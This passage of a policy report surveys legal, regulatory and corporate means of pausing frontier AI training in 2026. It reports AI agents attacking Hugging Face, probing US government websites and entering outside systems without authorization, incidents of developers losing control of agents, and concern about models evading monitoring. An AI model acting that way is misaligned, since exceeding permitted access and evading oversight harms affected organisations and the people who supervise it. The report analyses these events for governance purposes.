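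The US government paused some research on dangerous viruses by withholding new funding. On October 17, 2014, the White House stopped new federal funding for "gain-of-function" experiments that might make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous or easier to spread, and asked scientists with existing grants to stop voluntarily. The pause affected 21 projects, and the National Institutes of Health later let ten of them continue. It ended in December 2017, when the government adopted a new system for reviewing such experiments.

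That pause took effect without a new law because the government was paying for the research. Frontier AI developers use private money, so a funding pause would reach some university work but not the largest training runs. To stop those runs quickly, the government would need something like the FAA's emergency power, which Congress created before it was needed.

### Whether a halt hands the lead to China

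An American halt wouldn't bind Chinese developers, who could use the time to catch up. If they started nine months behind and kept their normal pace, a six-month halt would cut the American lead to three months. A one-year halt would put China three months ahead. Officials might then find it politically impossible to keep the halt in place, or American companies might drop their safety work to regain the lead.

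Lifland and colleagues reply that a domestic halt would also slow China, because Chinese developers would have less to copy. Those developers train on the outputs of American models and, according to American officials, steal American methods. *America First*, an essay on whether the United States could pace alone, argues that only the United States can currently produce a frontier model. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* describes China's strategy as accepting a lag of one or two years while putting AI to practical use faster. It says smuggled chips and stolen American advances keep that lag from growing to four or five years.

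The size of this effect matters a great deal. If Chinese developers moved at half their normal speed without new American models to learn from, a six-month halt would reduce a nine-month American lead to six months, and a one-year halt would reduce it to three. With a starting lead of only four months, China would be two months ahead after a one-year halt, even at half speed.

Sources disagree about how much China depends on American models. Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026) quoted an American official saying that Washington saw distillation as the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Chinese developers could also keep learning from American models released before the halt. The first AI Futures option might make this easier, since American companies would have more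 computing to sell to customers. The second would have those companies publish the safety research they do with a quarter of their computing.

Strange Loop Canon's *Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China* warns that safety rules tend to expand once they exist. A halt intended for six months could last much longer if an agency had to certify that training was safe before it resumed. The China objection is therefore much stronger against an open-ended halt than against a short one with a fixed end date. The United States probably wouldn't lose its lead during a short halt unless that lead was only a few months.

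### Emergency powers and new laws on the four tests

The president has no clear legal power to halt frontier training inside the United States. The allocation power in the Defense Production Act is the best existing candidate, provided Congress extends it beyond December 11. Congress could almost certainly pass a valid law against large training runs.

A president could issue an emergency order in a day, but Trump opposes a slowdown. Congress has passed major laws within weeks of a disaster. In ordinary times it would probably take more than six months, even if it had the votes to overcome a veto.

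A halt covering every large data center would be harder to evade than most other levers because it would bind developers that own their data centers, such as Google and SpaceXAI, as well as those that rent computing power. Developers could try to move training abroad, but they would need scarce chips there and perhaps an export license for their models' weights. The halt would not bind Chinese developers.

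An emergency order would be vulnerable to legal challenge as soon as it was issued. A statute would be less vulnerable, but the president could still decline to enforce it.

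## Courts, state attorneys general and European regulators

A judge can order a company to stop doing something even if Congress has passed no law on AI training and the president opposes a slowdown. State attorneys general and private groups are now asking judges to restrict AI developers, mostly under general laws on consumer protection and public nuisance. European regulators can act without going to court first, but their powers mainly cover what companies sell in Europe and how they use Europeans' personal data.

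### How a judge can stop a company before trial

An injunction is a court order to do something or stop doing it. Damages are money awarded for harm a defendant has already caused. A case can take years to reach trial, so a plaintiff who wants a quick halt first asks for a temporary injunction.

| Order | How soon a judge can issue it | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Temporary restraining order | Within a day or two of the request | Up to 14 days in federal court, usually renewable once |
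| Preliminary injunction | Weeks or months after the request | Until the case ends |
| Permanent injunction | After the plaintiff wins, often years after filing | Until a court changes or lifts it |
| Damages | After the plaintiff wins, often years after filing | The defendant pays and can carry on |

The Supreme Court held in *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (2008) that a plaintiff seeking a preliminary injunction in federal court must show that they are likely to win the case, that they are likely to suffer irreparable harm without the order, that the balance of hardships favors them, and that the order would serve the public interest. Courts apply much the same test to temporary restraining orders, but in an emergency a judge can issue one before hearing from the defendant.

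Most of the states' suits against AI developers are in state courts, which have their own tests for injunctions. California judges weigh the plaintiff's chance of winning against the harm to each side. If the attorney general shows a reasonable probability of winning under a law that provides for injunctions, the judge presumes that the harm to the public outweighs the harm to the company. The company can overcome that presumption by showing that the injunction would cause it grave or irreparable harm. A developer ordered to stop training could probably show this.

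California's case against Uber and Lyft shows how long a state's lawsuit can take. In May 2020 the state's attorney general sued both companies in San Francisco for treating their drivers as contractors. A judge granted a preliminary injunction 97 days later, but delayed it for ten days so that the companies could appeal. An appeals court then suspended it just before it was due to take effect. That court upheld the injunction in October, but in November voters exempted the companies from the law, so the order never changed how either company worked.

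Private plaintiffs in California, unlike public officials, also usually have to post a bond to cover the defendant's losses if the injunction turns out to be wrong. Halting OpenAI's research for six months could idle about $12.5 billion of computing, so the bond could be far more than any nonprofit could afford.

### Which lawsuits would reach training

| Plaintiff | Order requested | Would it reach training? |
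|---|---|---|
| California | End unlawful practices and a public nuisance | Only if a judge attached conditions to development |
| Eight states | Change ChatGPT; in some suits, restrict self-improving models | In some suits |
| Florida | No new OpenAI models without outside oversight | Yes |
| Four nonprofits | No systems more capable than those of November 12, 2026 | Yes |

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on November 16, 2026, over its models' attack on Hugging Face. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports his allegation that about 700 AI agents attacked the platform over two and a half days. Bonta also alleges that OpenAI admitted to investigators it had lost control of agents in more than 80 incidents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27.

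Bonta argues that developing advanced models without the necessary safeguards is a public nuisance, meaning an interference with rights the whole community shares. Boone (2026) reported in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that Bonta wants a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits they produced. Such an order could require OpenAI to isolate its tests better, which might delay some research, but it would not necessarily stop a training run. OpenAI replied that Bonta had singled it out over a problem every major AI company has identified.

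The eight states that sued on October 14 mainly want changes to ChatGPT, which they allege encourages delusions and self-harm and gives dangerous medical advice. But Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026) reports that some also want to restrict the development of self-improving models unless OpenAI can show the models are aligned with human values. There is no agreed test for that, so a strict order could amount to a ban. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that Iowa also brought a separate claim over OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents.

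A state judge might hesitate to control research in another state. According to News From The States, Iowa sued the game platform Roblox and asked a judge to require safeguards or ban the company from doing business in Iowa. Under a similar order, OpenAI would lose customers in Iowa but could still train models in Texas.

Florida's June suit against OpenAI sought damages and changes to how ChatGPT treats young users, the Miami Herald reported. In September the state asked the judge to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight. The judge had not ruled by mid-November, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026), which relays a Reuters report.

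In the same report, an OpenAI spokesperson said the company had paused training its most capable models after Florida's filing and would not resume until it had more safeguards. If the filing caused the pause, a lawsuit slowed frontier training before any judge ruled on it. But the timing doesn't prove this, because OpenAI was also responding to the Hugging Face attack, and Bonta had opened his investigation that month. A voluntary pause also helps OpenAI in court, because the company can argue that a judge doesn't need to order what it has already done.

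The broadest request comes from four nonprofits, including the consumer group Public Citizen. On November 12 they filed suit in San Francisco against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business. They want to stop the companies from developing or deploying anything more capable than their best systems on that date, and to stop AI systems from autonomously carrying out or directing research to make AI more capable (Hetzscholdt, 2026, *Four nonprofits are suing OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, and SpaceX*).

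Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) relies heavily on the companies' own warnings. It quotes Dario Amodei's estimate of a 25 percent chance that the future of AI goes "really, really badly". These warnings make it harder for the companies to dismiss the danger as science fiction, but they don't show that training a model is illegal.

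Hetzscholdt thinks the nonprofits have strong evidence of safety problems but a much weaker case for a freeze. He points out that companies can sometimes control a system they don't fully understand. Under California's Unfair Competition Law, private plaintiffs, unlike Bonta, must also have lost money or property because of the conduct they challenge. California judges can decline to use that law to settle complex questions of economic policy, which they may prefer to leave to legislators.

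### Why damages work more slowly

*8 States sue OpenAI for child safety concerns* (Chat GPT Is Eating the World, 2026) counts about 80 injury and state lawsuits and 29 copyright suits against OpenAI in the United States. The blog argues that a large enough award could bankrupt the company. But a bankrupt developer could keep training models while it reorganized.

Meta's experience suggests that state lawsuits against OpenAI could take years to resolve. Newsroom America's *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) reports that 42 attorneys general joined litigation against Meta in 2023. Meta reached a settlement with states in August 2026, which the website Chat GPT Is Eating the World puts at $16.7 billion. That sum would pay for four months of OpenAI's planned computing in 2026.

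Civil penalties could be much smaller. Bonta is seeking $2,500 per violation from each of two OpenAI entities. If the judge counted each of the 700 agents as one violation by each entity, the penalty would be $3.5 million, less than OpenAI plans to spend on computing in 40 minutes. The penalty would be far larger if the judge counted every customer whom OpenAI had misled.

### Powers over OpenAI's charitable parent

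OpenAI began as a nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, which still controls the for-profit company, OpenAI Group. State attorneys general supervise charities, so those of California, where OpenAI is based, and Delaware, where it is incorporated, could have challenged its October 2025 restructuring in court. They let it proceed on conditions.

Under those conditions, the foundation appoints and can remove the company's directors. On safety and security questions, the directors must consider only OpenAI's mission of benefiting humanity, not its shareholders' profits. A safety committee reviews models and can halt a release (Shopifreaks, *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack*, 2026).

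Neither attorney general can order a halt directly. They could sue to enforce the conditions, or argue that the foundation's directors have betrayed its charitable purpose and ask a court to replace them. The new directors could then replace the company's board with people willing to stop training. Each step would need evidence and probably a contested hearing, so the process is unlikely to finish within six months.

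In May 2026 a coalition of more than 50 organizations asked Bonta to revisit the agreement, according to Economic Security Project's *CA Attorney General Must Revisit His Deal with OpenAI* (2026). His November suit names the foundation as a defendant but relies on consumer and nuisance law, not on his powers over charities. Those powers would not help him against Anthropic, Google, Meta or SpaceX, because no charity controls those companies.

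### California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act

California's SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish and follow a safety framework and to report serious safety incidents to the state. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million in penalties per violation. The law gives officials no power to stop a training run or block a release.

The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in 2025 would have banned the release of a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that dropped the ban and brought the law closer to SB 53. The amended law takes effect on January 1, 2027, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

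SB 53 could still support an injunction through the Unfair Competition Law, which lets Bonta ask a judge to stop any unlawful business practice. Ignoring a published safety framework might count as one. If a developer had promised in its framework to stop training under certain conditions, Bonta could ask a judge to enforce that promise. Nobody has tested this approach, and using it would give developers a reason to make vaguer promises.

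### What the European Commission can order

The European Union's AI Act has rules for general-purpose models, which can perform a wide range of tasks. The rules took effect on August 2, 2025, and the European Commission's power to enforce them began a year later. Developers of models that were already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. In November 2025, the Commission proposed delaying other parts of the Act, but not the August 2026 enforcement date.

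The Commission can demand documents and test a model, with access to its source code if necessary. If it finds a serious risk, it can require the developer to reduce the risk, restrict the model's availability in the EU, or withdraw it from the European market. If the company refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For OpenAI, 3 percent of this year's expected revenue would be about $1 billion, or eight days of its planned spending on computing.

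The Commission's AI Office has asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information about AI agents that hacked outside organizations, Bot Mutiny reports, citing Euronews. Legal experts disagree about whether the AI Act applies to those incidents, partly because it exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. But the Commission's guidelines treat a model's life as starting with its main training run, so a developer that plans to sell a model in Europe may have to manage its risks during training.

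A market ban in Europe would leave a developer free to train the same model in America and sell it there, so the ban could slow development only by reducing the developer's revenue. If a quarter of OpenAI's expected $35 billion in annual revenue came from the EU, losing all of it for six months would cost the company about $4.4 billion, or 4 percent of its reported cash.

### Italy's four-week block

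Italy's data protection authority showed how quickly a European regulator can act. On March 30, 2023, it ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data, citing a data leak, a lack of age checks, and doubts about OpenAI's legal right to use personal data for training. The order took effect immediately, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy by the next night.

In April the authority listed the changes it wanted, including clearer privacy notices and a way for people to object to the use of their data in training. OpenAI made enough of them to restore the service on April 28, four weeks after the block began. Some Italians had bypassed the block with software that hides a user's location. OpenAI could keep training its models during the block because the order covered only the data of people in Italy.

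The authority acted against the Chinese developer DeepSeek in January 2025, within days of its chatbot becoming popular worldwide. DeepSeek released an improved version of its main model two months later.

### Copyright suits and orders to delete models

No copyright suit or deletion order is known to have stopped a frontier training run. Music publishers came close to a direct test when they sued Anthropic in October 2023 and sought a preliminary injunction against training on their song lyrics. A federal judge refused in March 2025 because the publishers hadn't shown irreparable harm. The case was still going three years after it began, when Law360's *'I Can't Get An Answer'* reported that the judge found Anthropic's fair use arguments "slippery".

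Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement with authors required it to destroy its pirated book files but not the models it had trained. Other authors opted out and sued six AI companies, seeking more money, Publishers Weekly reported.

Ross Intelligence, a small AI company that made a legal search tool, shut down in January 2021 after a copyright suit by Thomson Reuters left it unable to raise money. The largest developers have far more cash and lawyers.

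The US Federal Trade Commission has made several companies delete models. In 2021, for example, the photo app company Everalbum agreed to delete facial recognition models it had trained on users' photos without proper consent. A similar order against a frontier developer would take away a finished model, but the developer could train a replacement without the disputed data, perhaps within a couple of months.

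Restricting data has not stopped training either. In August 2024 Ireland's data protection regulator went to court to stop the social network X from using Europeans' posts to train Grok. X agreed within days to suspend its use of some of the data, and Musk's xAI released Grok-2 less than a week later.

### Courts and regulators on the four tests

Judges have broad power to stop unlawful conduct, but plaintiffs still have to show that frontier training is unlawful. The European Commission clearly has the power to remove a model from the European market, though not to stop a company from training one in America.

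A judge could issue a restraining order within days, and might well do so after an AI disaster. Without a disaster, plaintiffs are likely to wait much longer. Bonta sued 118 days after OpenAI acknowledged its role in the Hugging Face attack. If he sought a preliminary injunction and the case moved as quickly as the one against Uber and Lyft, he would get it in late February 2027.

A clear injunction would be hard for a developer to evade, because a judge can fine the company for disobeying and hold its executives in contempt. But most of the suits target only OpenAI, so its rivals could continue their work. The nonprofits' suit covers the five largest American developers. Another suit accuses four of those five of illegally agreeing to slow down.

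An appeals court could suspend an injunction within days, as happened with Uber and Lyft. Congress could also override the state laws behind these cases, though 36 attorneys general opposed an earlier attempt to do so (California Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Bonta, Bipartisan Coalition Urge Congress to Stand Up*, 2025). An injunction that survived both threats could last until the end of a trial, and a developer couldn't get it lifted just by lobbying the White House.

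## AI companies' own decisions and agreements

A developer can stop its own training run faster than any court or regulator can, because its engineers can halt the program without waiting for an injunction, license or new law. Whether it does so depends on who controls the company and what its rivals are doing.

### Who can order a stop

| Developer | Who can stop a run | Who could replace them |
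|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Sam Altman or the board | The OpenAI Foundation, which appoints the directors |
| Anthropic | Dario Amodei or the board | The company's trust and its voting shareholders |
| Google DeepMind | Demis Hassabis or Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai | Google's two founders, through their votes |
| Meta | Mark Zuckerberg | Nobody without his consent |
| SpaceXAI | Elon Musk | Nobody without his consent |

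Anthropic designed its Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees own no shares in the company, to choose a majority of the directors. The trustees can't order a halt to AI development themselves, so they would have to appoint directors willing to do it.

Shareholders would struggle to win a lawsuit against directors for stopping a training run. Judges usually defer to a board's honest business decisions. OpenAI and Anthropic are also public benefit corporations, whose directors must weigh the public interest as well as profit.

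OpenAI's crisis of November 2023 showed that a board with full legal power can still be forced to reverse its decision. On Friday, November 17, the board of the nonprofit that controlled OpenAI fired chief executive Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. By Monday, Microsoft, which had invested about $13 billion in OpenAI, had offered jobs to Altman and anyone who followed him. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to accept unless the directors resigned. Late on Tuesday, the board agreed to bring Altman back, and most of the directors who had fired him left.

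OpenAI's board wasn't trying to stop a training run when it removed Sam Altman. Emmett Shear, who briefly replaced him, said the reason was not a specific disagreement about safety. The employees also stood to gain from a planned share sale that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. But a board that ordered a long pause could face the same threat of mass resignations, and researchers who left for a rival would speed that rival up.

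### Promises to pause

In March 2023, thousands of people signed an open letter asking AI developers to pause training models stronger than GPT-4 for six months. No leading developer paused. Elon Musk, who signed the letter, incorporated the AI company xAI that month.

In September 2023, Anthropic released its Responsible Scaling Policy, the first of its kind. The company promised to pause training if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. OpenAI and Google DeepMind later published policies under which they might also halt development. At a May 2024 summit in Seoul, 16 companies promised not to develop a model if they couldn't keep its risks below a threshold. Each company set its own thresholds and judged for itself whether it had crossed them.

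Anthropic removed its unilateral pledge in February 2026. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told Time magazine that Anthropic wouldn't help anyone by stopping training while competitors raced ahead. The company also argued that tests often couldn't show clearly whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, and that some safeguards needed government help. Its new policy still promised to delay development, but only if Anthropic led the race and thought the risk of catastrophe was significant.

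Kaplan's argument is reasonable if a pause by one company only changes who builds the dangerous model. But Anthropic was known to have competitors in 2023, and its pledge was valuable because it was supposed to hold despite them.

No developer is known to have stopped a training run under these policies before 2026, though companies did delay releases. OpenAI held back the largest version of GPT-2 for nine months in 2019 and spent about six months testing GPT-4 before launching it in 2023. OpenAI could keep working on its next model during both periods.

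### The calls for pacing in 2026

The July letter *Pacing the Frontier* asked the US government to help create the means to slow AI development, but didn't ask anyone to slow down yet. Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed it. The signers included Amodei, Kaplan and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, according to *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026).

On September 12, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called for pacing frontier AI development because AI was speeding up its own development and because a more capable group of agents like those that attacked Hugging Face could cause a catastrophe. He committed Anthropic to "embedded evaluators", outside inspectors with access like an employee's. Limits on the speed of progress would need agreement among companies in democratic countries, and eventually with governments such as China's.

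*Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee* (Trent, 2026) reports that Altman, Musk and Hassabis all agreed within hours. Trump did not, and Open Magazine's *AI's Brake War* quotes his response: "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" Later that month, Trump agreed with President Xi to share information about AI dangers but said the United States would not be "putting on brakes", according to *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026).

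Embedded evaluators can find problems but can't stop a training run. Karpf (2026) argues in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that they will be weak without government backing. If AI companies pay them well, they depend on those companies, and if they earn far less than the engineers beside them, they will want jobs at the companies. Evaluators would still make it harder for a company to secretly break a promise to slow down.

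On September 29, Trump and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which uses Trump's preferred term for AI. The companies promised four layers of protection: controls on models during training and use, an internal team to check those controls, an outside auditor, and a board committee to receive the reports (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

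The accord created no legal requirements and set no limit on speed. Trump called it "morally binding". Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Sacks wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility", while Amodei called the accord only "a start". The board committee could matter most, because directors who learn of a serious problem are more likely to order a stop.

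Two months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposed principles for a federal law but called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". His reasons were that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that AI has great benefits, and that developers can build it safely. He added that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed this.

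Anthropic also promised not to use a new frontier model to improve later models for the first 14 days after training it. Amodei himself recommended 60 to 90 days, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026).

The promised 14-day wait before using a new model delays research by less than 14 days, because researchers can keep using the previous model. If the new model would make research 50 percent faster, the wait delays progress by less than five days. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, thinks the promise is hopelessly inadequate, and supposes that only six more generations of Claude may remain before a critical point. Six waits would delay progress by about four weeks in total.

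### OpenAI's proposed limit and Kaplan's reply

OpenAI proposed limiting models' abilities instead of how fast they improve. In late November, Pachocki suggested that developers adopt common limits and cross each one only when they could understand and monitor their models well enough (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*). On November 30, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, endorsed the idea in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*.

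The suggested measure is perplexity, which shows how well a pretrained model predicts text. At each point in a text, the model gives a probability p to the word that actually comes next. The model's loss is the average of −ln p, and its perplexity is e raised to the power of that loss. A perplexity of 10 means the model is as uncertain as if choosing among ten equally likely words, so lower is better.

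Unlike a limit on computing power, a limit on perplexity would count gains from better methods. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes a METR staff member who prefers perplexity to computing power for that reason.

Kaplan replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), publishing Anthropic's own figures and offering to collaborate. He also raised three objections, which 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) summarizes. One is that perplexity misses what a model later learns through reinforcement learning, in which it practices tasks and receives rewards. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than its o3 model, so a perplexity limit would have stopped GPT-4.5 first, even though it scored 137 on Anthropic's measure of general ability and o3 scored 149.

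Kaplan's second objection is that a developer could make a model's perplexity look worse without weakening the model. His third is that the limit would push developers toward more reinforcement learning, which he thinks is more likely to produce models that act against human intentions. He would also track finished models' abilities, their skill at evading monitoring, and how much they speed up AI research.

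These objections are strong if perplexity is the only limit, but OpenAI had already suggested using other measurements with it. A bigger gap is that OpenAI hasn't said where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that crossed it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*).

| Statement in 2026 | What it commits anyone to do |
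|---|---|
| Employees' letter, July 28 | Nothing |
| Amodei's first essay, September 12 | Anthropic will admit embedded evaluators |
| White House accord, September 29 | Six companies will adopt controls and audits |
| Amodei's second essay, November 30 | Anthropic will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve others |
| OpenAI's proposal, November 30 | Nothing until companies agree on limits |
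| Kaplan's reply, December 4 | Nothing |

All of these commitments are voluntary. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) calls the standard Anthropic wants its rivals to copy "still woefully inadequate".

### What the companies actually delayed

OpenAI stopped training its most capable models twice in the summer and autumn of 2026. The first stop followed the Hugging Face attack in July. In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gave a second reason for caution: early evidence that its unreleased Astra model might have reached the company's "critical" level of hacking ability. Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that the company had moved resources to safety.

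OpenAI announced the second stop on September 25, hours after disclosing that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on US government websites. The stop covered training, testing and any use of tools by the most capable models. Four days later OpenAI released a new model with a "critical" rating for hacking, according to Le Recul's *OpenAI suspend l'entraînement de ses modèles, puis en sort un nouveau* (2026). The stop halted work on future models but did not delay one that was already finished.

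Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026) reports that OpenAI resumed training on October 1 after an 11-day pause. OpenAI had announced the pause only six days earlier, so some work may have stopped before the announcement. It therefore lost 6 to 11 days, or between 3 and 6 percent of a six-month period. OpenAI didn't announce the restart until October 23, when Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) appeared, so for three weeks rivals couldn't tell from its public statements that the pause was over.

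Anthropic delayed for longer, postponing pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly to protect the model's weights and improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it acts as its developers intend. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, quotes Amodei calling the delay "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The company used the time to fix more than 18,000 security issues. It also delayed full internal use of one frontier model and paused general releases of new ones.

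Anthropic can continue its experiments during the delay. If training methods become three times as efficient every year, they improve by about 14 percent in six weeks, so the postponed run may produce a slightly better model than it would have in November.

By early December, the growth of AI capabilities had not visibly slowed. Anthropic's unreleased November model scored well above Fable 5.2, its strongest released model, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). METR also estimated in November that Anthropic's research had sped up over the past year. Anthropic's delay is too recent to show up in these results and would mainly affect models finished in 2027.

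### Why companies hesitate to slow down alone

The table shows the problem for two equally strong companies. The first number in each cell is how good the result is for company A, and the second is how good it is for company B.

| | B slows | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A slows** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B slows, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by slowing. If B races, A gets 1 by racing and 0 by slowing. A therefore races whatever B does, and B reasons the same way. Each gets 1, but would have gotten 3 if both had slowed.

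A penalty for breaking an agreement to slow down could make slowing a company's best response to a rival that slows. The penalty would have to exceed 1 point if auditors caught every violation, or 2 points if they caught only half.

These numbers are for a company that wants to race even when its rival has slowed. Amodei and Altman, however, both say they would prefer that everyone slow down. If racing alone is so dangerous that it is worth only 2 points instead of 4, a company should slow if it thinks there is more than a 50 percent chance that its rival will. That threshold is harder to reach with four rivals. If each independently has an 80 percent chance of slowing, the chance that all four do is only 41 percent.

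Public statements can raise that confidence, but actions that put a company at a disadvantage are more convincing. OpenAI says its September pause came "at a real competitive cost". But a company that stops only after its own agents misbehave hasn't shown that it would stop because a rival did.

### Agreements and antitrust law

AI companies that agree with each other to slow down might break antitrust law, although a company that slows down alone doesn't. The Sherman Act bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and an agreement among competitors to limit what they produce is a classic violation. Customers who win such a case get three times their losses.

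On September 18, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that their leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026). The case looks weak so far. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the Supreme Court held that similar behavior by competitors isn't enough to support such a claim without facts suggesting that they agreed on it. The four companies haven't announced a joint limit, and all of them have kept developing models.

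A real agreement would carry more antitrust risk, even if its purpose was safety. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended their ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition led to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court rejected this defense, saying that only Congress could decide that competition itself was harmful. Agreeing on how to test models is legally safer than agreeing on how fast to improve them. Pachocki's proposal that each company adopt the limits individually may reduce the risk, but a court could still infer an agreement if they all did so together.

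Amodei has asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, but Altman has said safety work needn't wait for one. Most of the antitrust experts who addressed the issue in the US Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

A permanent part of the Defense Production Act lets the president approve voluntary agreements among companies for national defense, and gives the participants a defense against antitrust suits. The Federal Emergency Management Agency used it during the pandemic so that companies could coordinate medical supplies. That agreement took effect in August 2020, five months after Trump declared a national emergency. A similar agreement among AI companies could meet the six-month limit, but only if the president wanted it.

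### Refusals and strikes by staff

Employees can slow a developer by refusing to work on a project, striking or resigning. In 2018, about 4,000 Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, which used AI to analyze military drone footage, and about a dozen resigned. Within months, Google decided not to renew its contract for the project. The contract was a tiny part of Google's business, whereas frontier training is the main business of OpenAI and Anthropic.

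If half of a developer's research labor stopped, software progress would slow by 32 percent under Greenblatt's formula. If AI systems already did half the work and kept running, a strike by half the human researchers would slow progress by only 15 percent. A strike by the few engineers who keep a large training run going could slow progress more, at least until the company replaced them.

A judge would have trouble ordering strikers back to work. In *Jacksonville Bulk Terminals v. International Longshoremen's Association* (1982), the Supreme Court would not let a federal court order dockworkers to load ships bound for the Soviet Union, even though they had refused for political reasons. But a company might lawfully fire people who struck over a model's danger to the world rather than their own working conditions.

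So far, staff have protested but not gone on strike. Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, resigned days before Amodei's September essay and accused Anthropic and OpenAI, where he had also worked, of acting irresponsibly. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment work at Anthropic, publicly agreed with Coxon about the danger but stayed. Enough people signed the July letter to mount a serious strike, but none of them threatened one in it.

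### The pause on recombinant DNA research

Biologists in the 1970s provide the best example of researchers stopping their own work. They had learned to join DNA from different organisms and copy it inside bacteria, and some feared creating bacteria that caused cancer or resisted antibiotics. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, had already put off one of his experiments after a colleague objected.

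In July 1974, Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists worldwide to postpone two kinds of experiments. One would put genes for toxins or antibiotic resistance into bacteria that didn't naturally have them. The other would insert DNA from animal viruses, including some that caused tumors. The group had first met in April, so the pause took about three months to arrange. It began as soon as the letter appeared.

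No scientist is known to have broken the voluntary pause on some recombinant DNA experiments, which lasted about seven months. In February 1975, about 140 people met at Asilomar, California, and agreed to resume most of the work under safety rules matched to each experiment's risk. The US National Institutes of Health turned this approach into formal guidelines in 1976.

The pause had no legal force, but few laboratories could do the experiments, and most depended on public grants and the respect of their colleagues. The scientists also specified which experiments to pause and planned a meeting to decide what came next. Hardly anyone was making money from the technique yet. Even fewer organizations develop frontier AI, but they have billions of dollars at stake and keep much of their work secret.

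Later biologists had less success. In 2015, organizers of an international summit called it irresponsible to create babies with edited genes before scientists had settled the safety questions and society broadly agreed. Three years later, the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced that he had created gene-edited babies.

### Companies' own decisions on the four tests

Each developer's leaders clearly have the power to stop its training, but agreeing with competitors to stop is legally risky unless the government protects the agreement.

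AI companies can act within hours, and in 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped or postponed frontier training. OpenAI acted after its agents caused trouble. Anthropic had also reported four cases of its models entering outside systems without authorization, as Mascellino notes, but Amodei said no incident prompted its delay. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI have not announced comparable delays.

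A company that decides on its own to stop frontier development has no need to evade that decision, but it can define the stop narrowly and continue its experiments. Its rivals can continue development and hire its staff. Outside evaluators could expose breaches of a joint agreement to stop, provided every company gave them access.

These decisions are easy to reverse. Anthropic's 2023 pledge lasted 29 months, and OpenAI's September stop lasted at most 11 days. Anthropic has said it will extend its current delay if it isn't satisfied with its safeguards by January.
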